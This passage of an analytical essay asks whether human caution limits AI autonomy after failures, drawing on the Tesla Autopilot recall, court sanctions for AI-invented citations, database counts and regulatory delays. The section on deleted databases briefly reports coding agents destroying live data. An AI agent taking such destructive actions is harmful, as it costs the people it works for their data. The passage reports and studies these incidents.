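Tightening rules after failures takes less foresight than approving a system in advance, which requires a regulator to guess how people will behave with it after a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents to lead to tighter rules, so human caution might still limit AI's autonomy even if it comes late. But the early failures would have to be small enough to recover from, and the rules would have to tighten as fast as the technology spreads.

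### Four responses to a failure

| Response | Example | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing autonomy | A Texas lawyer bans his staff from using AI after fake citations reach a court | The brake works, but late |
| Adding friction | A car warns its driver more often | People accept some cost for safety, though autonomy falls only if they behave differently |
| Replacing the human check with an automated one while autonomy grows | An AI reviewer screens an agent's commands instead of the user | People learn from failures without becoming less willing to delegate |
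| Doing nothing | A developer restores a hobby site from backups and carries on | Either there is no brake, or the failure cost less than preventing it |

People taking autonomy back after a failure is the best evidence that caution limits it, provided they don't soon return it. If a developer turns approval prompts back on for only a week after a scare, the agent soon has as much freedom as before. Added warnings are harder to interpret, because people can learn to satisfy them without paying attention, as the Autopilot drivers in the IIHS study did by nudging the wheel.

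Replacing a human reviewer with an automated check doesn't fully support either side of the argument. It isn't reckless if the automated check catches more failures than the person did, but it leaves the system doing more by itself, even though caution is supposed to limit its autonomy.

Doing nothing after a failure can also be reasonable. Someone who expects an agent to fail once in 1,000 tasks and sees it fail on the 900th has learned almost nothing about its reliability. They have a reason to give it less autonomy only if failures turn out to be more frequent or more harmful than they assumed.

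### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). More than two years later, on December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) quotes Tesla's explanation that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

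Tesla sent the remedy as a software update that added controls and alerts, particularly for drivers who used Autopilot away from highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. These changes mostly made Autopilot less convenient to use without reducing its autonomy. But drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose the use of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, as Teslarati reported. This suspension did withdraw autonomy, and it was aimed at the people who misused Autopilot most. George McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, had restarted Autopilot after each of his 23 lockouts.

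NHTSA objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Krisher gives the example of a more pronounced slowdown, meant to make it obvious that Autopilot had turned off. Drivers had to activate this themselves, although 111 of the crashes in NHTSA's earlier investigation had happened after a driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. A driver who doesn't know this can happen is unlikely to look for the setting.

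The compulsory parts of the recall reached nearly all the cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90% had been remedied as of the first quarterly report, from May 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025.

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. The agency listed 20 crashes of cars that had received the update, none with a recorded injury. So the update had not solved the problem, but we can't tell whether crashes had become rarer without knowing how far the cars had driven. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left some later safety updates out of the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads.

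Krisher reports that investigators could not find a difference between the warnings drivers received before and after the recall. But in the letter, as quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA reported no difference only in how the sequence of warnings began, and only in tests with the cabin camera covered. The update would therefore have done little in this respect for a driver who tapes over the camera, but it may have done more for drivers with a working camera.

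Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". Missy Cummings, later an expert witness against Tesla in *Benavides*, took the query as a sign that "the feedback loop is working". If so, it works slowly, as NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion in the 31 months since it opened the query. Tesla has since stopped selling Autopilot separately in the United States and Canada, so any finding would come too late to affect what new buyers in those countries get.

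Tesla offers those buyers FSD instead. Two years after the recall, Musk said the latest version of FSD would let drivers text in some traffic, which implies fewer warnings about phones. In Europe, Tesla agreed to stricter driver monitoring. The company knew about the same crashes on both continents, so the crashes alone can't explain the difference. European regulators' power to refuse approval is a more likely reason.

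### Fines, suspensions and a signature

Courts can punish the person who skipped the check, so they should be a better test of whether people learn. Judge Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata* $5,000 in June 2023. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual fine at $1,500 to $5,000, Bloomberg Government reported. By December 2025 an Oregon court had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. An Indiana court had already written that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", as Liu and colleagues note.

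Large sums are still unusual. Vaquill found a payment in 158 of 587 American cases involving lawyers, or 27%, and the median payment was $3,000. That is far below the roughly $20,000 needed in the earlier example to make a purely selfish lawyer look up a citation. A suspension could easily cost a lawyer more than $20,000, but only 116 of the cases, or 20%, record a professional sanction. In one of them, *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each in June 2026 and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

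Other judges do almost nothing about false citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which a dissenting judge complained of "an astonishing number" of wrong and invented citations and wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. Lawyers cannot know in advance which kind of judge they will get.

Some courts have tried warnings. In May 2025 the federal court for the Southern District of Texas issued a standing order telling everyone who files there not to use AI without checking its output. In July one of its judges was dealing with a brief in which the only real case cited was one the opposing lawyers had supplied. The lawyer may have filed it before the order, so this does not prove the order failed.

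Florida went further. Several of its local courts had begun requiring people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. In *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these orders with a single statewide rule. Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a judge can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The court also barred local courts from requiring disclosure of AI use.

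Florida made the duty to check more explicit and removed a small obstacle to using AI. The rule takes no autonomy away from the software. It depends on the signer looking up the citations, which is the check that had already failed. Signers also already had to state that there were good grounds for what they filed. The rule might still help people who represent themselves, if they read it, because it specifies what to verify. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule of its own and decided against it.

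Punishment does not reform everyone. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat his mistake and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, tried to correct a brief that cited fake cases, but the brief they filed to fix it had more of them (Masnick 2026, *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*). The Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from his invented quotations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa notes that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

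Such stories spread because they are absurd, and they may be rare. Pfefferkorn found only five repeat offenders in 114 cases. But this is weak evidence that the other lawyers reformed, because a lawyer who learned nothing would usually not be caught again either. If 22% of unchecked AI-written briefs contain a fake and 6% of those end up in Charlotin's database, a lawyer who filed ten more such briefs would have only a 12% chance of appearing there again.

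### Did publicity work?

Every sanction is also a warning to other lawyers. When the *Mata* story broke in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected it would "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. The database then had 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

In February 2025, Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British AI hallucination cases, knew of two or three and thought the problem would soon fade as the technology improved. By late October 2026 he had 100 confirmed or suspected cases and wrote that he "was proved wrong" (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

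The growth of Charlotin's database gives a rough idea of the worldwide trend. Bloomberg Government reported 712 cases on December 29, 2025, and the database held 1,352 when Charlotin's page was archived on April 25, 2026. Vaquill and Robert give the two latest totals, 2,184 and 2,334.

| Period | Cases added | Added per month |
|---|---|---|
| May 25 to December 29, 2025 | 596 | 83 |
| December 29, 2025 to April 25, 2026 | 640 | 166 |
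| April 25 to October 10, 2026 | 832 | 151 |
| October 10 to November 23, 2026 | 150 | 104 |

The rate of documented cases doubled around the turn of the year, stayed fairly steady until October and then fell by about a third. If lawyers and litigants were using AI more throughout, even a steady rate would mean fewer documented cases per use.

However, the steady period may partly reflect how fast Charlotin could work. In December 2025 he was adding five or six cases a day, or 150 to 180 a month, and told Bloomberg Government that it was "starting to feel a bit too much". The database then grew at about that pace for nine months. His capacity isn't fixed, because referrals and automated searches help him. But freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing* also reported in 2026 that the database could not keep up.

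Robert gives separate counts for each quarter of 2026, which fall from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin has apparently found about 230 older cases since then, a quarter of the total for those years. Another 59 cases would bring the third quarter level with the second, so late discoveries could erase much of the decline. The fall looks sharper in the fourth quarter, with about 66 cases a month compared with 125 in the third, but Charlotin has had the least time to find the newest cases.

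Even a real decline would have several possible causes, because the number of documented cases is roughly

AI-assisted briefs × share nobody checks × chance that an unchecked brief contains a fake × share of bad briefs that end up documented

This product fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If the number of AI-assisted briefs grew by 20% in that time, the product of the other three factors must have fallen by 32%. More checking by people could explain that whole fall, if the share of unchecked briefs dropped from 3.4% to 2.3%. Better models could also explain it, if the chance that an unchecked brief contains a fake dropped from 22% to 15%. It could even have happened with no improvement in the briefs, if the share of bad briefs that end up in the database dropped from 6% to 4%.

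The decline would be evidence of caution only if lawyers were checking more, and Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. The Russian magazine TechInsider describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references, though the references were not specifically legal. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in ChatGPT's free models up to late 2025, so the gains may be recent or may not have reached users of free tools. If better models explain the decline, even lawyers who never check references would get into trouble less often.

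Failures may also have become harder to detect. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A simple lookup does not expose these errors.

American lawyers, who have the most training and the most to lose, had shown little sign of learning by autumn 2026. Vaquill counted 207 cases involving them in all of 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October 12, an increase from about 17 to 38 a month. Their embarrassment did not prevent similar failures in other professions. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* examined 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

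This may be partly because the people who need the lesson keep changing. Most people in Charlotin's database represented themselves, and many of them will never write another brief. A court can teach one of them to check citations and see the same mistake from someone else the next week. Fast growth creates a similar problem even when people keep using a technology, because if the number of users doubles every year, at least half of them have less than a year's experience.

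### What changed after the deleted databases

Replit and Railway responded to their best-known failures by limiting what an agent could destroy. After the PocketOS deletion, the known changes came from Railway, which held the data, not from Cursor, the coding tool.

Replit's separation of test databases from live ones takes back some autonomy, because it keeps an agent working on a test copy away from live data. Railway's wider undo window leaves the agent as free as before but reduces the damage from its mistakes, which weakens the case for checking. In the earlier example of a laptop with customer data, reading commands was worthwhile if more than one in 64,000 was dangerous. If an undo window cut the average damage from $20,000 to $500, the threshold would be one in 1,600. Some developers who had been over-delegating would then no longer be doing so, even though their behaviour had not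 changed.

The developers and their critics drew narrow lessons, such as keeping a copy of the data on another machine and not storing an unrestricted token. Both precautions would help more than approval prompts that nobody reads, but neither reduces how much an agent does without asking. It is unclear whether any of the developers who lost data went back to approving each command.

Developers as a group did not take autonomy back after Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion spread widely in late April 2026. In June, the share of Claude Code users with an allow-rule for shell commands was still rising. Some people may have tightened their settings in response, but more were loosening theirs. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of incidents were also more likely to approve actions without close review. Personal experience of an agent's mistakes does not reliably make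 people return to approving actions manually either, since experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more than new ones.

Anthropic's switch to auto mode in August 2026 is the clearest case of replacement. The switch also removed some autonomy by suspending very broad allow-rules, but users had not asked for this, so it is evidence of Anthropic's caution rather than theirs.

### Who learns, and how fast

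Vendors can learn from a failure within days when it is easy to correct. Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his ruling in *Mata* as a warning. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both imported the text as if it were a real case, including links to other fake cases. UNC Law Library recounts that within a few days the databases had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling about the danger of invented cases.

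Customers would not have paid more for a legal database that included the fabricated case *Varghese*, so vendors had no commercial reason to keep such errors. Their motives are mixed when a correction makes the product less convenient, which may be why Tesla left part of its remedy optional. They have much less reason to hesitate over corrections that let a system do more by itself, such as an undo window or an automated reviewer. Without outside pressure, vendors will therefore tend to respond to failures by making autonomy safer, and will reduce it only where they can't make it safer.

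Individuals have a harder time learning because most never experience a serious failure. Lawyers have been able to read about *Mata* since 2023, but hundreds have repeated the mistake.

Rules can bind people who haven't learned from failures, but they come late. NHTSA took more than two years to go from its first Autopilot investigation to a recall. Florida's rule took effect almost exactly three years after Castel's decision. Charlotin's database grew twentyfold in the 18 months before November 2026, partly because he got better at finding cases.

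Suppose the use of a system doubles every year and a rule takes three years to arrive. By then the system is used eight times as much, so the rule has to prevent seven eighths of the failures just to bring their number back to where it started. If the rule had arrived after three months, it would have had to prevent only 16%.
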